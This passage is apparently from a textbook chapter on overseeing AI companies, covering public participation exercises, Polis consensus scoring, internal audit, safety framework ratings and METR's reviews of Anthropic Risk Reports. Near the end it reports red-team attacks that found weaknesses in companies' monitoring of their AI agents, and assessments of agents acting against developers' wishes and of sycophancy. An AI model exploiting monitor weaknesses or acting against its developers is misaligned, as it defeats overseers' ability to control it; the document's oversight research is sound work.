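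Defenders can reply that a strong check may rarely need to act, because executives who know that a committee will reject a weak safety case may never submit one. Serious conflicts may also be uncommon. If a committee had to overrule management about once every ten years, the chance of seeing no such conflict in two and a half years, roughly the age of OpenAI's committee, would be about 77% (0.9 to the power of 2.5). So the lack of a public clash is weak evidence either way about the committee's power.

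OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing better records. For each of the two delays that Kolter described, it could give the date management had wanted, the committee's objection, what changed and how long the release was delayed. It could also publish the contract that gives the committee its approval right and say when the committee first heard about the agents' behaviour. All of this could go in the public report on its mission that its agreement with California already requires at least once a year.

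Anthropic could publish the agreement that governs the trust and any other agreement that restricts how it chooses directors. It could also report each year whether the trust had asked for an outside review, whether it had voted on a decision that relied on marginal risk, and how its members had voted. Companies could remove technical details that might help an attacker. The most informative record from either company would be of a case in which the chief executive wanted to release a model, the directors or trustees disagreed, and the company did not release it.

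## Bringing affected people and outside experts into decisions

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are meant to serve humanity, but the public has no vote on who runs them. AI companies can also ask people directly for their views, through surveys, workshops, public forums and councils of outside experts. Researchers call this stakeholder engagement, where a stakeholder is anyone who is affected by a decision or can affect it, including people who never use the product.

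In a survey of 51,993 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 43% said they trusted independent experts.

### The ladder of participation

An organization can ask people for their views without giving them power over the decision. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes eight levels of participation in public planning, each giving citizens more say over the result than the one below. The examples here apply the ladder to Wren, the invented company with the email assistant.

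| Rung | What people can do | Example at Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nothing, because the organisers only want to persuade or "cure" them | A workshop that exists to collect flattering quotes |
| Informing | Learn what the company is doing | A notice telling landlords that software may write to them |
| Consultation | Give an opinion | A survey of landlords |
| Placation | Advise, while the company keeps the right to decide | A seat for a tenants' charity on an advisory group |
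| Partnership | Negotiate with the company | Rules that Wren and a landlords' association must both agree to change |
| Delegated power, citizen control | Hold most of the seats, or run the programme | A panel of customers and landlords that decides what the assistant may agree to |

Arnstein described informing, consultation and placation as "tokenism" because people involved in these ways may be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say.

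The ladder ranks power, but giving participants more power does not always lead to a better decision. Wren's landlords know how a rent dispute goes wrong but would be poor judges of how to block a hostile email. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) condensed this and similar schemes into four modes: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process. They did not assume that every project should aim for ownership.

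### From invitation to decision

If Wren wants to hear from the people who will receive its assistant's messages, it first has to choose whom to include. The volunteers from its product trial are easy to reach, but they use the assistant and mostly like it. A random sample of the public would contain few landlords and even fewer clinic receptionists, so Wren would have to look for them.

Participants then need enough information to form a view. Wren could show them real exchanges with the names removed, including one in which the assistant accepted a rent increase. If it showed only successful exchanges, it would get more favourable answers and learn less.

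Partnership on AI's *The Role of Stakeholder Engagement in AI* lists focus groups, workshops, interviews and user testing as ways to gather views. A survey reaches more people, but a discussion lets participants hear objections and change their minds. For example, a receptionist might welcome an AI assistant until a colleague points out that it could book and cancel appointments all night.

Wren must then turn the views into a decision, and participants usually lose their influence at this stage. Suppose most landlords want every message to begin by stating that software wrote it. The product team fears that landlords will ignore such messages, and the launch is three weeks away. The participants have gone home, and managers weigh the request against the deadline without them.

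Participants can also lose influence before the process starts, when the company chooses the question. If the company asks landlords only how a rent-negotiating assistant should word its messages, they have no chance to object to software negotiating rents.

Finally, Wren should report back, for example by publishing each request, what it decided and why. Meta has a duty to reply to its Oversight Board, but a company that runs a survey has no such duty unless it creates one. Promising to reply would also help with the decision itself, because managers would need a reason they could publish before refusing a request.

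### What companies do in practice

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface. Only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing what it should optimise. None let participants rule out AI as a solution. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 spoke to those people only once.

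These were projects whose leaders cared enough about participation to write about it. Ordinary commercial projects probably involve people less.

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues studied commercial AI labs by interviewing 12 people, nine of whom worked at AI companies, between September 2022 and January 2023. Most had volunteered because they already knew about public participation, but they tended to list methods they had heard of rather than used. The most common practice was to consult outsiders, generally experts in a field rather than members of the public, about a product's design. Groves and colleagues concluded that outside participants got no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

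The sample is small, and companies may run projects that these employees did not know about or could not discuss. But if enthusiasts inside a company cannot name an example, their colleagues probably do not rely on public input.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with practice by reading 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveying 130 people who work on AI, and interviewing ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended engaging stakeholders as a way to share decision-making power more widely. But the practitioners' most common reason, selected by 58%, was to understand stakeholders' needs, which interviewees explained mainly meant building something customers would buy. Only 11% of survey respondents wanted to give a say to the people their system affected.

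The gap between affecting a group and involving it was widest for people who bring in no revenue. In the survey, 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public in developing it. For affected people who do not use the system, the figures were 32% and 11%. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. But only about five of the 130 practitioners involved the public, too few for a statistical test to detect anything but a large difference.

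Engagement also tended to come late. The usual methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing whether people could use the product (41%), both of which require at least a prototype. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective with its users or others it would affect. Their own managers, or a customer's managers, had set it.

Even when companies consult people early, they may not want to hear the answers. One interviewee in *Going public* was told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another, interviewed by Kallina and colleagues, described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". These are only two people, but they described the same pressure to separate research teams. Nearly half of Kallina's interviewees said the main difficulty was persuading colleagues to act on what they had learned.

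Legal duties seem to matter more than guidance. The 28% of practitioners who engaged stakeholders to meet legal requirements ranked that reason second in importance, on average. Most of Groves's interviewees also wanted some regulation, though one warned that companies would look for ways around it.

### Five public exercises

The largest developers have run some exercises to gather public input. In 2023 Anthropic worked with a non-profit organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, to let members of the public write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Also in 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave.

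Meta has held several Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read background material, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts. In the first forum, in 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Another, in 2023, was about generative AI.

More recently, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's preferences with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that a version of Claude conducted with Claude users over one week in December 2025.

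| Exercise | People | Question | Effect the company reports | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | A test model, and one new principle for Claude 3 | Votes, calculations and both constitutions |
| Democratic Inputs | Ten teams, which recruited their own participants | How could the public set rules for AI? | A new team at OpenAI to work on public input | The teams' published work |
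| Meta's 2023 forum | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should chatbots follow? | The results would inform Meta's work | Participants' opinions before and after the discussions |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best? | Some changes to the Model Spec | The rankings, and the Model Spec before and after |
| Claude user interviews | 80,508 users in 159 countries | What do you want from AI, and what do you fear? | The results inform "how we build Claude" | Totals and selected quotes |

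The exercise with the most people has the least clear effect on a product, partly because of its format. Anthropic's interviewer invited people to wave a "magic wand", and they described their hopes for work, family and health. A company can respond to those hopes in almost any way it likes. In another exercise, participants voted on rules for a chatbot, and engineers could use their answers directly.

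The most common worry in the interviews was that AI is unreliable, which 27% of people raised, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22%. Anthropic used the results to choose further research, including a study of whether Claude improves its users' lives over time, but nobody outside the company can trace a change in Claude to the interviews.

### How the Polis score chooses statements

Anthropic gathered rules from the public with Polis, an open-source tool that governments have also used. Participants could vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after enough votes. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes.

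Polis then groups people by how they voted, not by age, race or party. People who agree with the same statements end up in the same group, and Anthropic's exercise produced two groups.

The next step is to score each statement. A simple count of votes would let a large group outvote a small one every time. Huang and colleagues instead used Polis's measure of "group-aware consensus", which multiplies together the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees. Polis estimates that chance as

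(agreeing + 1) / (voting + 2),

where "voting" includes people who passed. The extra 1 and 2 keep small numbers from producing extreme results. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement and that person agrees, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 100%.

Take two groups of 100 people, all of whom vote. A statement that 98 people in one group and 38 in the other support has average support of 68%. Its score is

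(99/102) × (39/102) ≈ 0.37.

A statement with 65 supporters in each group has slightly lower average support, 65%, but scores higher:

(66/102) × (66/102) ≈ 0.42.

The score favours agreement across groups over total support. If two groups' estimated support averages m, and each group is a distance d from that average, the score is m² − d². For the same average, any gap between the groups therefore lowers the score.

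Group size makes almost no difference to the score, so a small group can come close to having a veto. If one group has 900 members and the other has 100, a statement supported by 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one has 88.5% of all votes but scores only about 0.29.

A minority gets this protection only if its members vote alike on enough statements for Polis to identify them as a group. Suppose each of two groups of 100 includes five wheelchair users, and all ten oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores (96/102)², or about 0.89, and passes easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, cautions that the public constitution involves a kind of majority rule, a problem the score reduces only for groups that Polis can identify.

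Anthropic's exercise used a high cut-off of about 0.72. If two groups supported a statement equally, roughly 85% of each had to agree for it to pass. Both statements in the example would have failed. A high cut-off produces rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as being respectful, and leaves out the disputes that a company most needs help with. The public's statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither made it into the constitution.

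### The researchers' own choices

The process depended more on the researchers' judgment than its formula may suggest. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after moderation. Most of what they removed was duplicated, nonsensical, offensive or off topic, but they also had to decide what a chatbot's rules could cover. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Agents that can send email could do so, and the same statement would now raise a serious policy question.

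The researchers set the cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which had 95, so that training was more likely to work and the two constitutions were easier to compare. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it meant that the length of the company's list determined how much of the public's list was kept.

Huang and colleagues also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They are unusually open about such decisions, and published the votes and calculations so that others could make different decisions.

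### What changed in the models

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

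This is good evidence that the choice of constitution affects a model. It is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers had no direct way to measure whether it followed each one. *C3AI* (2025) reviewed the field and described that question as still unexamined. The public also did not decide what the model should do when two principles conflict, which the training left to the model.

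Anthropic did not release the public model as a product, but in March 2024 it announced that it had added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Outsiders can compare that principle with the public's votes, but they have no version of Claude 3 without it to test.

In January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic wrote that it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but its announcement did not mention a public vote. The new format may be better for training, but it is harder for the public to write, because a thousand people can vote on separate rules much more easily than on a long argument.

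OpenAI's exercise led more directly to changes in a working document. Each participant read between five and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each one, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

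The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. As OpenAI acknowledged, the model that applied the Model Spec had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even where the document was vague. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different set could have produced a different figure.

OpenAI's researchers, with help from a model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It explained that participants had judged answers one at a time, without considering wider dangers such as large-scale political persuasion. This is a fair reason not to treat a survey as binding. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether this objection changed their minds, or check the final wording with them.

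This exercise is easier to check than most because the rankings and the successive versions of the Model Spec are public. Readers can compare them to see whether the text moved towards what people preferred, though only OpenAI knows whether it would have made the same edits without the exercise.

The Democratic Inputs grants had a less direct effect. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not be binding for the time being. It received nearly 1,000 applications. In January 2024, after the ten teams had finished, it set up a group to build on their work. Some teams had struggled to recruit people with poor internet access, or to reach agreement in groups with strongly opposed views. The programme therefore mainly produced knowledge about methods, some of which may have helped with the 2025 exercise.

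Meta's forum had the best conditions for careful thought, because people heard other views before giving their final opinions, but its effect on Meta's chatbots is hard to find. Participants discussed general principles. They could not correct the rules that let chatbots flirt with children, because those rules were in an internal document that participants were not shown.

### Expert councils and optional advice

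Companies can also consult specialists, who need less preparation than the public and can examine technical evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with eight members from fields such as psychology and psychiatry. OpenAI wrote that it remained responsible for its decisions. This puts the council, like most advisory ethics boards, on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder, where participants can advise but those in power still decide.

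On the day OpenAI announced the council, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the council's members had unanimously warned against the plan in January 2026, and that OpenAI had told them it would go ahead. OpenAI then postponed the feature and shelved it in March. The council's advice may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI was also having trouble telling adults from minors.

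Meta overruled outside experts more clearly in a dispute about Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It suspended the filters in 2019 and consulted specialists. According to lawsuits by US states, almost all the specialists considered the filters harmful, and senior staff supported a permanent ban. Mark Zuckerberg rejected the ban in 2020, citing demand from users. Meta has replied that it still bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

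A chief executive may have good reasons to disagree with experts, who do not have to weigh users' freedom to make their own choices. But in both cases, the public learned about the advice from journalists or lawyers. A company could avoid this and still protect its plans by letting its advisers publish a short summary of their advice after the product launches.

Outside advice on the most dangerous models is optional under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and other stakeholders, who can test safeguards or advise the Safety Advisory Group on a release. Their recommendations also inform OpenAI's written case for accepting a model's risks, but only "as available and appropriate". OpenAI could release a model without consulting any outsider and still comply with this part of its framework.

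Some flexibility is sensible, because an urgent fix should not have to wait until an outside expert is available. But a firmer rule could still require the company to get outside advice whenever a model reaches a new level of risk, or explain in writing to the board's safety committee why it didn't.

### Can participation do harm?

Mona Sloane and colleagues argued in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that involving people can exploit them or be just for show. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or rate answers help build AI for the company's benefit but have no control over it. ChatGPT's users did this kind of work when their thumbs-up ratings helped train the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and they had no say in how OpenAI used the ratings.

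Cosmetic participation, or "participation washing", lets a company answer its critics without changing the product. One of Groves's interviewees described the attitude as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." This can leave the affected group worse off than if nobody had asked, because the company will tell the next person who complains that it has already consulted people like them.

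Defenders accept much of this but argue that limited participation is still worthwhile. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, and that two hours was better than nothing. Huang and colleagues instead argue from fairness that people who disagree about values may still accept a set of rules if everyone had an equal chance to propose and vote on them.

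The two sides are partly describing different projects. In two hours, a few receptionists could show the company that Wren's assistant cancels appointments in a way their software cannot process. Fixing that would improve the assistant even if the receptionists had no power over decisions. But the same two hours would not justify claiming that clinics had approved the assistant, so whether a small exercise is honest depends largely on how the company describes it afterwards.

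Affected people can also own the project themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record phrases so that it could build speech recognition for the language. It collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, kept control of the recordings and refused to hand them to outside technology companies. It could do this because it owned the project from the start. That kind of ownership would be difficult to arrange for a model that a company has already spent billions of dollars building.

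### Cost, secrecy and people who do not use the product

Groves's interviewees said cost was a major obstacle. Companies have to find participants, pay them and employ people who know how to run a discussion. The $100,000 that OpenAI gave each team is a rough guide to what a serious experiment costs. That is a lot for a company like Wren but very little for a frontier developer, which is probably shorter of time than money. Staff also told Groves and colleagues that nobody was clearly responsible for this work and that companies did not reward it.

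Secrecy is harder to solve with money. A company racing a competitor to release a product will not want to show it to 1,000 strangers first. Some interviewees also said that publishing their methods could give away intellectual property or attract bad publicity. One way to keep a product secret is to consult people about a type of behaviour instead. Months before it tells anyone about its assistant, Wren could ask whether software should ever accept a new contract term on someone's behalf. OpenAI did something similar when it showed people sample answers without revealing its plans.

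Consulting affected people works less well for general-purpose models. Receptionists can easily picture an assistant that books appointments, but a model with thousands of uses gives them little to respond to. One of Groves's interviewees recalled that a public discussion of AI models in general had lacked focus and that the company had not found it useful. Developers could consult people about a few important uses, such as medical advice, but they would miss the uses they had not foreseen.

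A large number of participants does not make them representative. The 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed all used Claude and chose to take part, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 0.35 percentage points, does not apply. In Anthropic's separate survey of Americans, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI. Interviewing more Claude users would not correct for differences like this.

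OpenAI's participants had to read English, and a third of them lived in the United States. Huang and colleagues could match their sample to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company they used did not allow it. A discussion over several days would add another bias, because people with young children or two jobs are less likely to come unless the organisers pay them and arrange childcare.

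Companies often use substitutes for people they cannot easily reach. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which other people, or algorithms, stood in for stakeholders, and some researchers now use language models to answer interview questions. A simulated landlord is cheap and always available, but its answers can only reflect what the model has learned about landlords, and Wren will not get a complaint from it when the assistant does something unexpected.

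An organisation such as a tenants' charity can speak for people who have no time to take part. Because it knows of many cases, it can see patterns that a single tenant would miss. It also has its own priorities and may depend on donations, so Wren should not treat its view as that of every tenant. Consulting both a charity and a random sample of tenants would help, since each could raise problems the other had missed.

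Wren could also hear from people who aren't its customers after the launch. Each message from the assistant could include a link that lets landlords and receptionists report a problem without an account. If several landlords reported that the assistant had accepted terms that customers then denied agreeing to, Wren would have evidence of a fault that its customers might not yet have noticed.

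## Internal audit and outside review

A landlord who reports a fault in Wren's assistant cannot check whether anyone fixed it. Checking requires someone who can see the company's records and who reports to people with the power to act. Internal auditors and reviewers from other organisations both do this work. They provide what auditors call assurance, a statement backed by evidence about whether a company's controls work.

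### The three lines at an AI developer

Jonas Schuett, who also co-wrote the study of ethics boards, applied the three lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He put research and product teams in the first line, risk management, legal and compliance staff in the second, and internal audit in the third. At a frontier developer, the reporting might work like this:

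| Line | Who is in it | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers, engineers, product managers | Test results, incidents, and risks they want to accept | The heads of research and product, and through them the chief executive |
| Second | Safety, security, legal and risk staff | Whether the first line's tests and safeguards are good enough | The chief executive and the board's risk committee |
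| Third | Internal auditors | Whether the first two lines followed the company's rules, and whether the rules worked | The board of directors, with a copy to management |

Some jobs combine duties from more than one line. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer checks other people's work against the policy, which is a second-line duty, but also shares the right to approve a release. A safety team that designs a filter and then judges whether it is good enough has a similar double role. In both cases, an internal auditor may be the first person to examine the work who did not contribute to it.

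Having all three lines does not guarantee that they work. Wells Fargo had them while its staff opened accounts that customers had not requested, and in 2020 a US regulator brought charges against the bank's former chief auditor.

### Why more reviewers may not help

Suppose each of three reviewers misses a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in only 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that half the time they all rely on one shared report, so that they either all catch the flaw or all miss it. The chance that nobody catches it is then

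0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% ≈ 16%.

These figures are illustrative. Adding a fourth reviewer who used the shared report as often would reduce the 16% only to about 15.4%, and no number of such reviewers could bring it below 15%. If the original three relied on the report in a quarter of cases instead of half, the figure would fall to about 9.5%.

Even a careful reader of a report cannot see a test that its author left out, so a company that wants more reliable review should look for a second source of evidence before it adds another approver. Internal auditors can provide that evidence if they collect it themselves.

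### What internal auditors would examine

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers covered how these companies make decisions. Most of the checks concerned a particular model or a security certificate. The paper describes three levels at which internal auditors could work.

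A model-level audit tests the model and its safeguards, for example whether a filter still blocks requests for help with weapons when someone tries hard to get around it. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires rare skills, can delay a release, and goes out of date as attackers find new methods. A system-level audit covers the surrounding technology and procedures, such as who can copy a model's weights and whether anyone responds to an alarm. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work.

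A governance-level audit examines who made a decision, what they knew, and whether they had the authority to make it. It is the cheapest of the three types of audit and its findings last longest, but it can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security flaws, yet it left known flaws unpatched and hackers used them.

A system-level audit might have caught a failure at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had not run on these chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Testing the filters' accuracy would not have revealed that they were off. An auditor could have found the problem by listing every place where people used the models and checking whether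 the filters were running in each.

Gomez and colleagues compare staffing internal audit with employees, an outside firm, or a mixture of both. Employees know the systems and can examine secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues think a mixture gives AI developers the most flexibility, with an employee leading audit and bringing in specialists for particular jobs. They also warn against letting former safety staff audit controls those staff recently designed.

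Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release every 110 days. At a developer that kept up this pace, a yearly audit could examine about one release in three. They suggest adding continuous automated checks, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an incident. Even a rapid review would often finish too late to affect a release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. Auditors are therefore better placed to test the release procedure between launches than to rule on an urgent launch.

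The quality of an audit also depends on what auditors can access. Policies and organisation charts are fairly safe to share, but they describe only what a company intends. To learn what staff actually do, auditors need interviews, incident records and internal messages. Boeing had documented procedures for building its 737 MAX aircraft, but auditors had to examine the work itself to find that staff were not following them.

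Auditors can examine material that could cause great harm if it leaked, such as model weights and security logs, in a "clean room", on computers with no outside connection and no way to copy files. OpenAI limited the time and the number of queries when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the hidden reasoning of two models. If a company refuses access altogether, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check.

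### An audit of Wren's launch

Suppose Wren launches its email assistant, and its directors then appoint a head of audit and ask her to examine how the company decided to launch it. In an example plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 80 to 100 days of work for each audit.

The auditor begins with the rule on who may approve a launch, the board's minutes and the safety team's test plan. She then asks for messages between the teams, the test results, and the list of tests that nobody had time to run. She also requests the digital fingerprint of the version the safety team tested. The fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the software, that changes if anyone alters the software.

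Next she tests the controls by asking questions much like those Gomez and colleagues suggest. Did the launch go ahead with a written safety objection unresolved? Did the results meet the limits in Wren's own policy? Has a review ever stopped or changed a launch? Does the fingerprint of the tested version match that of the version customers received?

In this case, the fingerprints differ. Two days after the last safety test, the product team changed the assistant's instructions so that it would reach agreements faster. Nobody broke a rule, because Wren's policy does not require a new test after such a change. The auditor shows managers a draft so that they can correct errors of fact, then sends the directors this finding:

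| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| What happened | Wren launched a version that the safety team had not tested |
| Effect | The directors approved the launch using results for a different version |
| Recommendation | Block any launch automatically unless the fingerprints match |
| Management's response | Agreed, but the product team wants an exception for urgent fixes |
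| Owner and deadline | Head of engineering, 31 March |

The auditor discusses the finding with the directors without managers present. The directors then have to decide when to allow the exception for urgent changes, since the product team could call almost any change urgent. They might allow it only if the head of safety agrees in writing and runs the missing tests within a week. In April the auditor returns and tries to launch an altered version herself, because seeing the block work is stronger evidence than a manager's word.

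### Ratings of companies' safety frameworks

Outsiders cannot carry out such an audit, but they can compare what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each score.

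| Result | All criteria | Governance criteria only |
|---|---|---|
| Median company | 18% | 20% |
| A company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the group | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, which includes board oversight, audit and the functions that challenge management. This is mildly encouraging, because copying another company's committee structure is easier than inventing a new way to measure risk.

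The companies scored especially badly on independent checks. Seven of the 12 got 0% for the role of internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. Anthropic received 75% on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft received 25% each. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear at most companies who made the final decision or had a veto.

These scores measure what companies have published, which may differ from what they do. Large listed companies normally employ internal auditors, but such a company can still score zero if its framework gives them no part in model safety. Similarly, a board may have an active risk committee that the framework barely describes. It is more worrying when a high score hides a failure. Anthropic came first in the 2025 ratings during the period when its filters were not running on contractors' chats, and nobody could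 have discovered this by reading its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, including Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

A review of a company's own evidence can go deeper than a rating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. The first, in 2025, was a pilot report on sabotage, and Anthropic largely agreed with METR's comments. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

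Two months later, METR made its most detailed public criticisms when it reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was weak evidence.

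The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

Five of the 16 survey participants initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and afterwards wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Following up only on the worrying answers could also have biased the result, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure. The survey's title and wording made its purpose clear, which may also have biased the answers.

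METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that a model might still speed up progress enormously if it carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report. METR's review was useful largely because it did not depend on the survey, while a director who read only the Risk Report would have been misled by any error in it.

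METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the expected corrections. Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a new threshold for the automation of AI research and raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It is unclear how much METR's criticism contributed to either change. The August edition also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude is about as far from independent as a reviewer can be, since Anthropic trained it and the assessment concerns its own family of models.

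METR reviewed two sections of the August edition. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report itself. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) used a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. METR agreed in the second review that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

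On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers cannot check the reasoning, but they can rely on the judgement of an organisation that does not sell the models.

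The terms of METR's work have varied a lot:

| Subject of the review, and month of publication | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| February Risk Report, automated research (May) | The report and some internal documents | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Claude Opus 5.5 before release (September) | The model, for ten working days | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
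| August Risk Report, misalignment (October) | The report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| August Risk Report, automated research (November) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic chose METR to test Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) says the agreement was unpaid. METR has other income, and its *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026.

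### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who receives a report can question what is in it but may not know what else to ask for. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

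Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with a team from METR, on 15 October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and not to own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

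Earlier, shorter visits suggest that access helps. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses that reading a description of the monitoring would probably not have revealed.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its secrets METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Using the same method at all four companies makes it easier to notice when one is unusually careless.

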